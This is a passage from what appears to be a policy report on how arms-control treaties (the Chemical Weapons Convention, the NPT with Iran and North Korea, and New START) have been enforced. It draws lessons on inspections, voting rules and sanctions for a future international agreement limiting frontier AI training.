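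Many governments abstain to avoid offending either side, so it matters a great deal whether an abstention counts for or against an inspection. In 2020 the Council approved a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Even that majority would be too small to stop a challenge inspection. The nuclear test ban treaty has the opposite rule. If it enters into force, 30 of the 51 members of its council will have to approve each on-site inspection.

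### Why nobody has asked

No party had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have done so since. Syria's government hid weapons for a decade, and none of the many governments that suspected it used the procedure. This is strong evidence against the possibility that the threat of an inspection deters cheating so well that nobody needs to request one.

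Governments rarely explain why they didn't do something, so the evidence for other explanations is indirect. The OPCW says that parties have asked for different kinds of mission. Its inspectors have gone to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom on an ad hoc basis. Such missions make sense after a poisoning or a battlefield attack, because the country where it happened usually wants the inspectors to come. They would not help against a government that hid a stockpile at home and invited nobody.

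A party can also demand a written explanation within ten days. Forty-five states did so in October 2021 over the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Quinn, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*, 2021). Russia responded with a request of its own to the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Sweden, according to *Note Verbale No. 54 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (2021).

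In March 2026, two years after Navalny died in prison, five European governments submitted another request. Russia replied in eight days, according to the dates in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia had already argued that epibatidine, the toxin those governments say killed Navalny, falls outside the Convention. The argument is weak, since the Convention covers any toxic chemical meant for a forbidden purpose. A government can evidently meet the deadline for a reply without resolving the dispute.

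Russia's counter-request in 2021 also suggests that a government demanding entry to a Russian laboratory might soon have to open one of its own. That would carry much more risk than answering a letter, because foreign inspectors could see secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The risk is greatest for countries with large military research programmes, which also tend to have the best intelligence about other countries' violations and so are the most able to make a well-founded accusation.

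The inspectors might also find nothing. Five days could be enough to move a small stock, and some weapons are hard to tell from ordinary supplies. As Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* notes, a regime that has given up sarin can still wage chemical war with industrial chlorine. The accused state would present an empty result as proof of innocence, and the Council could then consider whether the accuser had abused its right to request an inspection and should pay some of the costs.

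Intelligence services have their own reason to object to challenge inspections. A request must include the information behind the suspicion and identify the site as precisely as possible, ideally with coordinates. The accused government may work out from this where the information came from, so a service with one good source inside a weapons programme will often prefer to protect that source rather than support a request.

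Nobody requested challenge inspections after attacks and poisonings, probably because other missions were available. For hidden stockpiles, the other three reasons seem more important. The accuser alone would run those risks for everyone's benefit, so the free-rider problem applies here too.

The United States and its allies chose air strikes over a challenge inspection, bombing Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested the inspection. An inspection would have been much easier to defend legally, but the request would also have revealed to the Syrian government which site to clean up. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged the parties to establish a precedent for challenge inspections, which is sensible but still requires some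 government to request the first one.

The OPCW trains inspectors for challenge inspections and keeps equipment ready, but many parties have not made the preparations the Convention requires. By May 2025, 51 had not designated the points where inspectors would enter, and 107 had provided no information about which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Parties have little reason to hurry, since no challenge inspection has ever taken place.

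### An exemption by statute

The Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the United States achieved a similar effect through domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. It also bars samples collected by inspectors from leaving the country for analysis, although the OPCW has a network of approved laboratories for testing samples elsewhere.

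Under the Convention, a host country may cover equipment on national security grounds but may not turn inspectors away. US law nevertheless allows the President to refuse a challenge inspection, which would breach the treaty. No President has done so, because no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. The US exemption may still have discouraged American officials from requesting one, since they would be demanding access that their own President could refuse.

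It is unclear whether other countries copied these exemptions. India's implementing statute, as reproduced by Indian Kanoon, acknowledges a duty to accept challenge inspections "on any facility or location", but that doesn't rule out an exception elsewhere in the law. These exemptions are easy to copy because a parliament can add one in a single sentence. Other parties may not notice it until they ask for an inspection.

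### Late, but not punished

The United States and Russia declared by far the largest stockpiles, and both openly missed the deadline for destroying them. The Convention gave them ten years, until April 2007, and allowed up to five more. Both received the full extension and still did not finish in time. In 2011 the parties voted, over Iran's objection, to let them continue destroying their weapons after the extended deadline, under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

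Nobody imposed a penalty, which was probably wise. Both countries were spending large sums to get rid of weapons they no longer wanted, and a penalty would not have sped up construction of the destruction plants. Chayes and Chayes would say that most breaches should be handled this way.

The other parties have shown Japan similar patience, but less goodwill. Japan must destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. It has missed four deadlines, according to the Chinese delegation in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), and the current plan ends in 2027. China responded in November 2026 by holding an event on the subject during the parties' annual conference, where its diplomats criticised Japan in front of representatives from more than 40 countries.

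### Syria

Syria broke the ban on using chemical weapons. In August 2013 a suspected sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. Syria then agreed under American and Russian pressure to join the Convention and surrender its declared weapons, which averted Western air strikes, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) recounts. The threat of force led to the destruction of a real arsenal under OPCW supervision, but President Bashar al-Assad's government concealed part of its programme, obstructed inspectors and went on attacking civilians with sarin and chlorine.

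Russia protected its ally Syria in the UN Security Council. In 2017 it vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation that had begun to name those responsible for chemical attacks, and the investigation ended that year. No party has a veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 the parties voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. It set up a team to do this for attacks in Syria, and in 2020 the team reported that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the chemical weapons it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the parties suspended its voting rights, a penalty they had never used before.

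I24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension largely symbolic, which seems right, because Assad lost a vote in an organisation he was already defying. The investigators had established the violation and the parties had responded, so p and s in the earlier condition were both high by then, but L was close to zero.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. A year later its delegate told the Security Council that OPCW teams had visited 23 sites with unrestricted access, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 the OPCW announced it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. The Council restored Syria's voting rights in July. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first verified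 destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, and in November they found what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

The OPCW made more progress in eighteen months with a willing government in Syria than in the previous decade with an unwilling one. The treaty did not bring that government to power, but its inspectors were ready when it came. Syria gained more from cooperating than the return of its vote. The day before the Council's decision, the United States said it would remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, as the Associated Press noted.

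### Russia

The United Kingdom considers Russia the gravest threat to the Convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russian operatives of using Novichok, a nerve agent, in a 2018 attack in England that led to one woman's death. It also says that Navalny was poisoned with an agent of the same family in 2020.

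The accusations about the war in Ukraine concern tear gas, which the Convention allows police to use but bans in war. A Ukrainian investigation, with OPCW help, concluded that a Russian drone dropped a tear gas canister on Ukrainian soldiers in September 2024 (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Ukraine says there have been 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left troops needing medical care.

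The OPCW confirmed that the samples contained tear gas, but it has not itself established who dropped it. In November 2026, 34 countries and the EU asked for the OPCW's procedures to be used to identify the perpetrators, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Russia denies the allegations and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons. It says it asked the OPCW in July 2025 for technical help with its own evidence, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

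Inside the organisation, Russia has so far lost only influence. It missed re-election to the Council in 2023 with 65 of the 66 votes it needed, and by November 2026 it could win only 46, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. These defeats may not be enforcement, because governments vote without giving reasons and many would have opposed Russia over the invasion of Ukraine anyway. Individual states took stronger action. More than twenty expelled Russian diplomats after the 2018 poisoning, and several imposed sanctions.

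### Declarations and surprise visits at data centres

An AI agreement could adopt the routine inspection system with few changes. Owners would declare their large computing clusters, the treaty body's staff would choose which ones to inspect, and national law would require the owners to admit them. The OPCW has shown that private companies will tolerate thousands of routine inspections if the rules protect their commercial secrets and their competitors face the same inspections.

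Surprise visits to undeclared sites would need more changes. Letting an inspection proceed unless a large majority blocks it is much better than giving the United States and China a veto, but experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a good voting rule is not enough to get governments to request inspections. An AI agreement could instead give its staff a yearly quota of short-notice visits and let them choose sites partly at random and partly from confidential tips. Governments could then report a suspicion without making a public accusation. The United States and China might well reject this, since they would lose control over who could visit their military sites.

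The Convention's version of managed access would be close to useless in a data centre. It lets a chemical plant log off its computers, which hides little from inspectors looking for chemicals, but in a data centre the computers hold the evidence. Chemical weapons can also leave traces in soil, in air and on surfaces, whereas an AI developer could delete its records. A five-day delay would cover more than half of the nine-day training run described earlier.

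The Convention's limits on laboratory tests are a more promising model for an AI agreement. A test that shows only whether a listed chemical is present protects a company's recipes. A device that revealed only how much computation a training run used could similarly protect a developer's methods, if both sides trusted it.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to the value of what states gave up. By the 1990s the United States and Russia had little military use for their chemical weapons and already planned to destroy them when they accepted inspections. Governments expect frontier AI to bring wealth and military power. Rivals would therefore have a stronger reason to request an inspection than any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has had, but the inspected state would also have more secrets to protect. Congress could copy the 1998 Act's exemption into an AI statute, and this time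 a President might use it.

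## Iran and the nuclear treaty: referral, snapback and force

Governments have pursued an accusation against Iran under the nuclear treaty for more than twenty years, whereas none has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. The case has gone through inspections, a formal finding, referral to the UN Security Council, sanctions, a negotiated deal and snapback, a procedure that restores sanctions automatically unless a vote keeps them lifted. Israel and the United States eventually went to war over Iran's nuclear programme.

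### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Iran ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1970, the year it entered into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The treaty allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, which are declarations and inspections meant to show that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

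The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Last year its inspectors worked at more than 1,400 sites, and the agency reached conclusions on 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Most of this work is routine, like the OPCW's visits to chemical plants.

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, has wide discretion over what counts as non-compliance and when to report it, even though the formal reporting procedure is mandatory. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that inspectors "shall" report a violation to the agency's Director General, who must inform the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report the matter to the Security Council. In 2004 the Board expressed serious concern about secret enrichment experiments in South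 Korea, an American ally, but made no finding of non-compliance. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022.

The Board can cut off technical aid and the agency can suspend a state's membership rights, but heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council. The five states that may keep nuclear weapons are the Council's five permanent members, so each can veto sanctions against itself.

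| Step | Who decides | What it takes | When it happened to Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of non-compliance | IAEA Board | A majority of those voting | 2005, 2025 |
| Report to the Security Council | IAEA Board | A majority of those voting | 2006, 2026 |
| New sanctions | Security Council | Nine votes out of fifteen and no veto | 2006–2010 |
| Snapback | One participant in the 2015 deal | A notification, unless the Council votes within 30 days to keep sanctions lifted | 2025 |
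| Oversight of sanctions | A committee of all Council members | Consensus | Blocked since 2025 |
| Authority to use force | Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Never |

### Sanctions that nobody vetoed

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, typically to 3 to 5 percent for power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. By November 2003 the IAEA had documented a long list of Iranian breaches, but Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, and the IAEA's Board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council at that point.

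The IAEA Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1 with 12 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005). The text of the IAEA resolution shows that it relied on the failures described in the 2003 report. In February 2006 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with support from Russia and China, which had abstained on the finding.

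The UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and neither Russia nor China vetoed any of them. The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. When Iran refused, the Council restricted trade in nuclear and missile technology, froze assets and later limited arms sales. Iran kept enriching. The heaviest economic pressure came from outside the UN. The United States penalised foreign banks that dealt with Iran, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Iran's crude exports fell by roughly half.

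### A veto that works in reverse

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium and accept additional inspections, in return for sanctions relief. The American negotiators wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, even if Russia or China objected.

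Security Council resolution 2231 gave participants in the Iran nuclear deal a way to restore UN sanctions, known as snapback. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes the procedure. A participant with a complaint first takes it to the deal's Joint Commission, which starts a process of up to 35 days unless the participants agree to extend it. If still dissatisfied, the participant can notify the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, the six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

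Russia could normally veto a resolution imposing sanctions. Under snapback, the Council votes instead on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto by Russia or any other permanent member would restore them. Even without a veto, the sanctions would return if seven of the fifteen members abstained or voted no, because the resolution needs nine votes to pass.

Russia and China could accept this arrangement in 2015 partly because it applied to Iran and not to them. It was also due to expire after ten years, on 18 October 2025.

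### The participant that paid nothing

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was respecting the nuclear limits. The United States considered the deal politically rather than legally binding. It faced no penalty for leaving, and would have vetoed any attempt to impose one in the Security Council. European governments set up a payment channel, INSTEX, to protect trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. Most large European companies had already left Iran because they could not risk losing access to American customers and banks.

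Iran complied for another year and then abandoned its commitments in steps, citing a paragraph of the deal that lets a dissatisfied participant stop honoring them "in whole or in part". In 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and on enrichment, in January 2020 it dropped the last restrictions on enrichment, and in February 2021 it ended the additional monitoring. Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent and accumulate nearly 50 times the permitted stockpile, according to IAEA findings in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

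The United States tried to use the deal's snapback procedure after it had left the deal. In August 2020 the Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran, and six days later the United States notified the Council of Iran's violations (Just Security, 2020). It argued that it could still trigger snapback because resolution 2231 named it as a participant (United Nations, 2020). Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and nearly all governments ignored the notification, so snapback had no effect. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

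### June to September 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities on 21 June. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, had been preparing an attack for months, so the finding probably gave it diplomatic cover rather than a reason to act. The Board had no power to authorise force, and the Security Council had not done so. The legal objections to the strikes resemble those to bombing a data centre.

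Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, 51 days before it was due to expire. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. In September, Iran reached an agreement with the IAEA on inspections, but the three governments did not think it met their conditions.

On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted to keep sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution fell five votes short, so no veto was needed to block it. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive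 Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had never completed the dispute procedure. They also considered that all of resolution 2231, and the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme, had ended on 18 October 2025. The resolution's wording favours the Europeans, because it requires only that a participant give notice of a violation it believes is significant. But the dispute procedure was supposed to come first. The Europeans had opened it in January 2020, the participants extended it indefinitely, and Russia could plausibly argue that it was never completed.

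### Sanctions without supervisors

The EU, Britain, Japan and Turkey were among those that applied the restored sanctions. The measures freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise missile development, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). Governments that support the sanctions say they bind every UN member. Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, disagree and do not intend to enforce them.

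Resolution 2231 prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions, but they could still keep the UN from supervising them. Snapback revived a sanctions committee that works by consensus, and the committee never met in its first year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It had no chair, and Russia and China rejected all eight candidates that UN officials proposed for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

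### War, and a referral after it

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. Iran and the United States agreed to a memorandum in June, but it soon broke down, and fighting was still going on in mid-November. American aircraft struck a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island on 17 November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

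The IAEA Board had still not reported its 2025 finding to the Security Council when this second war began. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Board deferred the referral three times before approving it on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which had supported the referral in 2006, voted against this one.

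The first referral led to sanctions before the end of the year. The second is unlikely to lead to new ones because Russia and China can veto them. They objected when the Council voted on 27 October to discuss Iran, but could not block the discussion because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. The Council then heard from the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, but this changed nothing in Iran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

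Inspectors have been able to visit the Bushehr power plant but not the bombed sites. Iran says it won't admit them to those sites until the war has definitively ended and its other conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire* (2026). A deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran's concerns about safety and espionage are plausible at a site that the United States may bomb again, but less convincing elsewhere. Grossi says Iran has also withheld access to facilities that nobody attacked.

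Iran remains a party to the NPT and denies wanting nuclear weapons. In late March, members of parliament introduced a bill to leave the treaty, and on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). One former foreign minister claims that all 290 members of parliament would support leaving if Khamenei agreed. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) also quotes a member of parliament's national security committee who fears that leaving would suggest Iran was moving towards a bomb. For now, Iran keeps any diplomatic protection that membership brings while refusing most of the inspections it requires.

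### North Korea's exit

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the Security Council a month later. China opposed sanctions, and the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon.

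The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear treaty as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. This has made little practical difference, because North Korea kept its weapons and does not admit inspectors. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up a monitoring team outside the UN, and Western governments could do the same for Iran.

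Some Iranian politicians may conclude that having a bomb is safer than remaining in the treaty, because nobody invaded North Korea after it left, while Iran stayed and suffered two bombing campaigns. But North Korea had other protection. It had artillery pointed at Seoul long before it had a bomb, and China had an interest in preventing its collapse.

### Who enforced what

| Obligation | Who enforced it | On what authority |
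|---|---|---|
| Iran's duty to declare nuclear material and admit inspectors | The IAEA Board, through findings and referrals | The agency's statute |
| The Council's demand that Iran stop enriching | The Security Council and states that applied its sanctions | The UN Charter |
| Iran's limits under the 2015 deal | Britain, France and Germany, through snapback | Resolution 2231, disputed by Russia and China |
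| Iran's nuclear restraint more generally | The United States and EU, through banking and oil sanctions | Their own laws |
| Iran's promise not to acquire a bomb | Israel and the United States, through air strikes | A disputed claim of self-defence |
| The sanctions relief promised to Iran | Nobody after the United States left, although Iran retaliated by dropping its own limits | The deal's text, according to Iran |
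| The nuclear powers' duty to pursue disarmament | Nobody | None that could compel them |

The NPT contains no penalties. The IAEA acted under its statute, but it could do little beyond documenting the violations and referring them to the UN Security Council. Most of the economic harm to Iran came from American and European measures outside the treaty, and the physical damage came from Israeli and American strikes that the treaty did not authorise. It is debatable whether the strikes count as enforcement, because although they reduced Iran's ability to build a bomb, Israel justified them by the danger of an Iranian weapon rather than by the safeguards breaches that the IAEA Board had found the day before it attacked.

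The last row matters most for an agreement between great powers. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued nine nuclear-armed states over their failure to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, among the NPT's five nuclear powers, had accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance. The Court dismissed that case in 2016 without deciding whether Britain had broken the treaty.

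### Slower, and harder to see

Supporters of pressure and force can point to substantial results. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants. Grossi told the Security Council in late October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild them. Sanctions also helped persuade Iran to negotiate the 2015 deal, under which it gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

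The critics' best evidence is the missing uranium. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of it are at one site but cannot verify this. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also doesn't know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains any uranium. Grossi's statement about the damaged facilities is therefore reassuring only about places that the agency can find and observe from outside.

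Inspectors had already lost some access in 2021, when Iran restricted monitoring, but they could still visit its declared enrichment plants until the bombing. An American diplomat, Jennifer Locetta, rejected Iran's security argument by pointing out that inspectors have worked throughout the war in Ukraine. But Ukraine wants them there, partly because they make an attack on its reactors less likely, while Iran has reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help the next attacker choose targets.

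Sanctions have a mixed record too. Iran went from a few hundred installed centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013 while the sanctions grew heavier. It shrank the programme when the United States and its partners offered relief in exchange for verifiable limits, and expanded it again after the United States withdrew the relief. This suggests pressure worked best when Iran could end it by complying. The strikes have probably delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also made it much harder to know how long the delay will last.

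An attack on an AI project could create a worse version of the same problem. Iran's uranium is hard to replace and gives off radiation that inspectors can measure, but a developer could copy a trained model to another country before the data centre was bombed, and the attacker might never know.

### When the violator has a veto

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on the NPT and the IAEA for its plan to halt large training runs, and cites them as evidence that states can govern dangerous technologies. That inference is reasonable for smaller countries. The United States and China might agree on sanctions against one of them, as they did against Iran in 2006, but they might also disagree, as they did in 2026, and an ally with a veto could then protect the violator.

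The United States and China are the most likely violators of a limit on frontier training, and the Security Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that, without some technical means of stopping each other's training, the great powers would be constrained mainly by the harm a violation would do to their reputations. The American exit from the Iran deal is a discouraging precedent, because the United States accepted that harm to leave a deal it simply disliked. The prospect of a decisive lead in AI would give it a stronger reason to do so.

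Snapback is still worth copying, though preferably outside the Security Council. Suppose the countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment agreed to suspend sales to any party accused of a serious violation, unless a large majority voted within a few days to continue them. The accused could not block the penalty by itself. The United States and China can already refuse to sell to each other, so the main benefit would be the advance commitment of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China would want a comparable penalty to use against the United States, perhaps an agreement to suspend exports of the refined rare earths that high-tech industries need.

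Governments would find such a rule easiest to accept before anyone knew who would break it. *Exposing nuclear non compliance* makes a similar case for generic Security Council resolutions, adopted in advance, that would apply to any state found non-compliant. But the United States and China, the two strongest members of an AI agreement, would know that the rule was written largely for them. They would have to give up the chance to protect themselves, whereas in 2015 Russia and China gave up the chance to protect Iran for ten years.

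The agreement would also have to say who may trigger the penalty. Resolution 2231 did not make clear whether a state that had left the deal could still do so, and the United States exploited that ambiguity. A party that has withdrawn, or stopped performing its own duties, should lose the right. A state that makes a false accusation should bear some of the costs, but not so much that states are afraid to accuse a great power. The staff who supervise the penalty should also take up their posts automatically, because otherwise the violator and its allies could block their appointment for years.

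Snapback's timetable would be far too slow for AI. The nine-day training run described earlier could finish three times within the 30 days, and the dispute procedure takes another 35. A shorter deadline would leave less time to check the evidence, so the suspension should at first be easy to reverse. Halting chip deliveries for two weeks would cost an innocent developer some money, but bombing its data centre could start a war.

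## New START: keeping the limits and dropping the inspections

Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023 but promised to stay within its limits. The United States called the suspension illegal and stopped sharing its own data, but it kept to the limits too. For three years the two countries observed the limits without inspections, and there was no higher authority to object. An AI agreement could end up the same way if a great power closed its data centres to inspectors but claimed to respect the training limit.

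### Counting warheads

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010 to limit strategic weapons, meaning long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The table compares the treaty's three limits with the last figures Russia declared and the American figures for the following March, as given in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

| What the treaty limited | Limit | Russia, September 2022 | United States, March 2023 |
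|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on deployed missiles and bombers | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,419 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 540 | 662 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. The two sides exchanged databases of their weapons and bases twice a year, and notified each other when a weapon moved in between. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, so an inspector could check it against the records. To check warheads, inspectors at a missile base chose one missile, the hosts opened its front end, and the inspectors counted the objects inside, which the hosts could keep covered. The treaty also forbade either side to hide weapons from the other's satellites. By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

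The treaty had no penalties and no court. If one side suspected a violation, it could raise the matter in a joint commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

### A suspension and its mirror image

Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, and Russia argued that Western visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. The United States answered that the exemption was meant for a specific problem at a specific site, and that Russian inspectors were free to come. In January 2023 it accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to hold a meeting of the joint commission.

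Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February. His foreign ministry claimed that the United States had committed a material breach by exceeding the treaty's limits and obstructing verification. It also claimed a fundamental change of circumstances, because the United States was now seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. As conditions for resuming, Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and to bring Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. These conditions had little to do with the alleged breaches.

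The United States replied that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia still had to perform all its duties. It then withheld its data update in March and, from 1 June, its notifications. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas and stopped providing telemetry, the flight data from missile tests. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes these steps as proportionate and reversible. Both countries continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

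By that summer the two governments were behaving almost identically, though Russia called its actions a suspension and the United States called its own countermeasures. Legally, a valid suspension releases both sides from their obligations while it lasts, whereas a countermeasure leaves the treaty in force and the other side in breach of it.

The American measures count as enforcement because they withheld information from Russia in response to its violation. They were easy to impose, but they failed. Russia had not requested an inspection in the United States since February 2020, so losing the right to inspect was not a severe punishment.

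### What satellites could still show

The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control experts, thought that satellites could probably confirm the limits of 700 and 800, because silos, submarines and bombers are large. The warhead limit was much harder to check by satellite, because a missile looks the same from outside whether it carries one warhead or several. Russia was also most likely to exceed this limit, since it was only one deployed warhead below 1,550 but 160 deployed missiles and bombers below 700.

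In January 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024. According to passages quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had probably been near the limit for most of the year and might have slightly exceeded it at times. American officials saw no large-scale activity above the limits.

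Russia mostly kept its promise to stay within the limits, as far as anyone outside the country can tell, but it had other reasons to do so. Extra warheads would have added little to an arsenal of that size, and the United States could have responded by loading more onto its own missiles. American analysts also had twelve years of Russian data to compare with their satellite images, but the Deep Cuts Commission still expected confidence in the warhead count to fade with time. If an AI agreement lost its inspections in the first year or two, the other parties would have almost no earlier data for comparison.

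### Two arsenals without a treaty

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two presidents used it in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. He said this needed only an American statement, not negotiations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) notes how far this departed from Russia's 2023 position that arms control could not be separated from the war in Ukraine. Trump never accepted the offer. On the day New START expired, he called it "badly negotiated" and said Russia was "grossly" violating it, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). He wants a new treaty that includes China, which refuses on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller.

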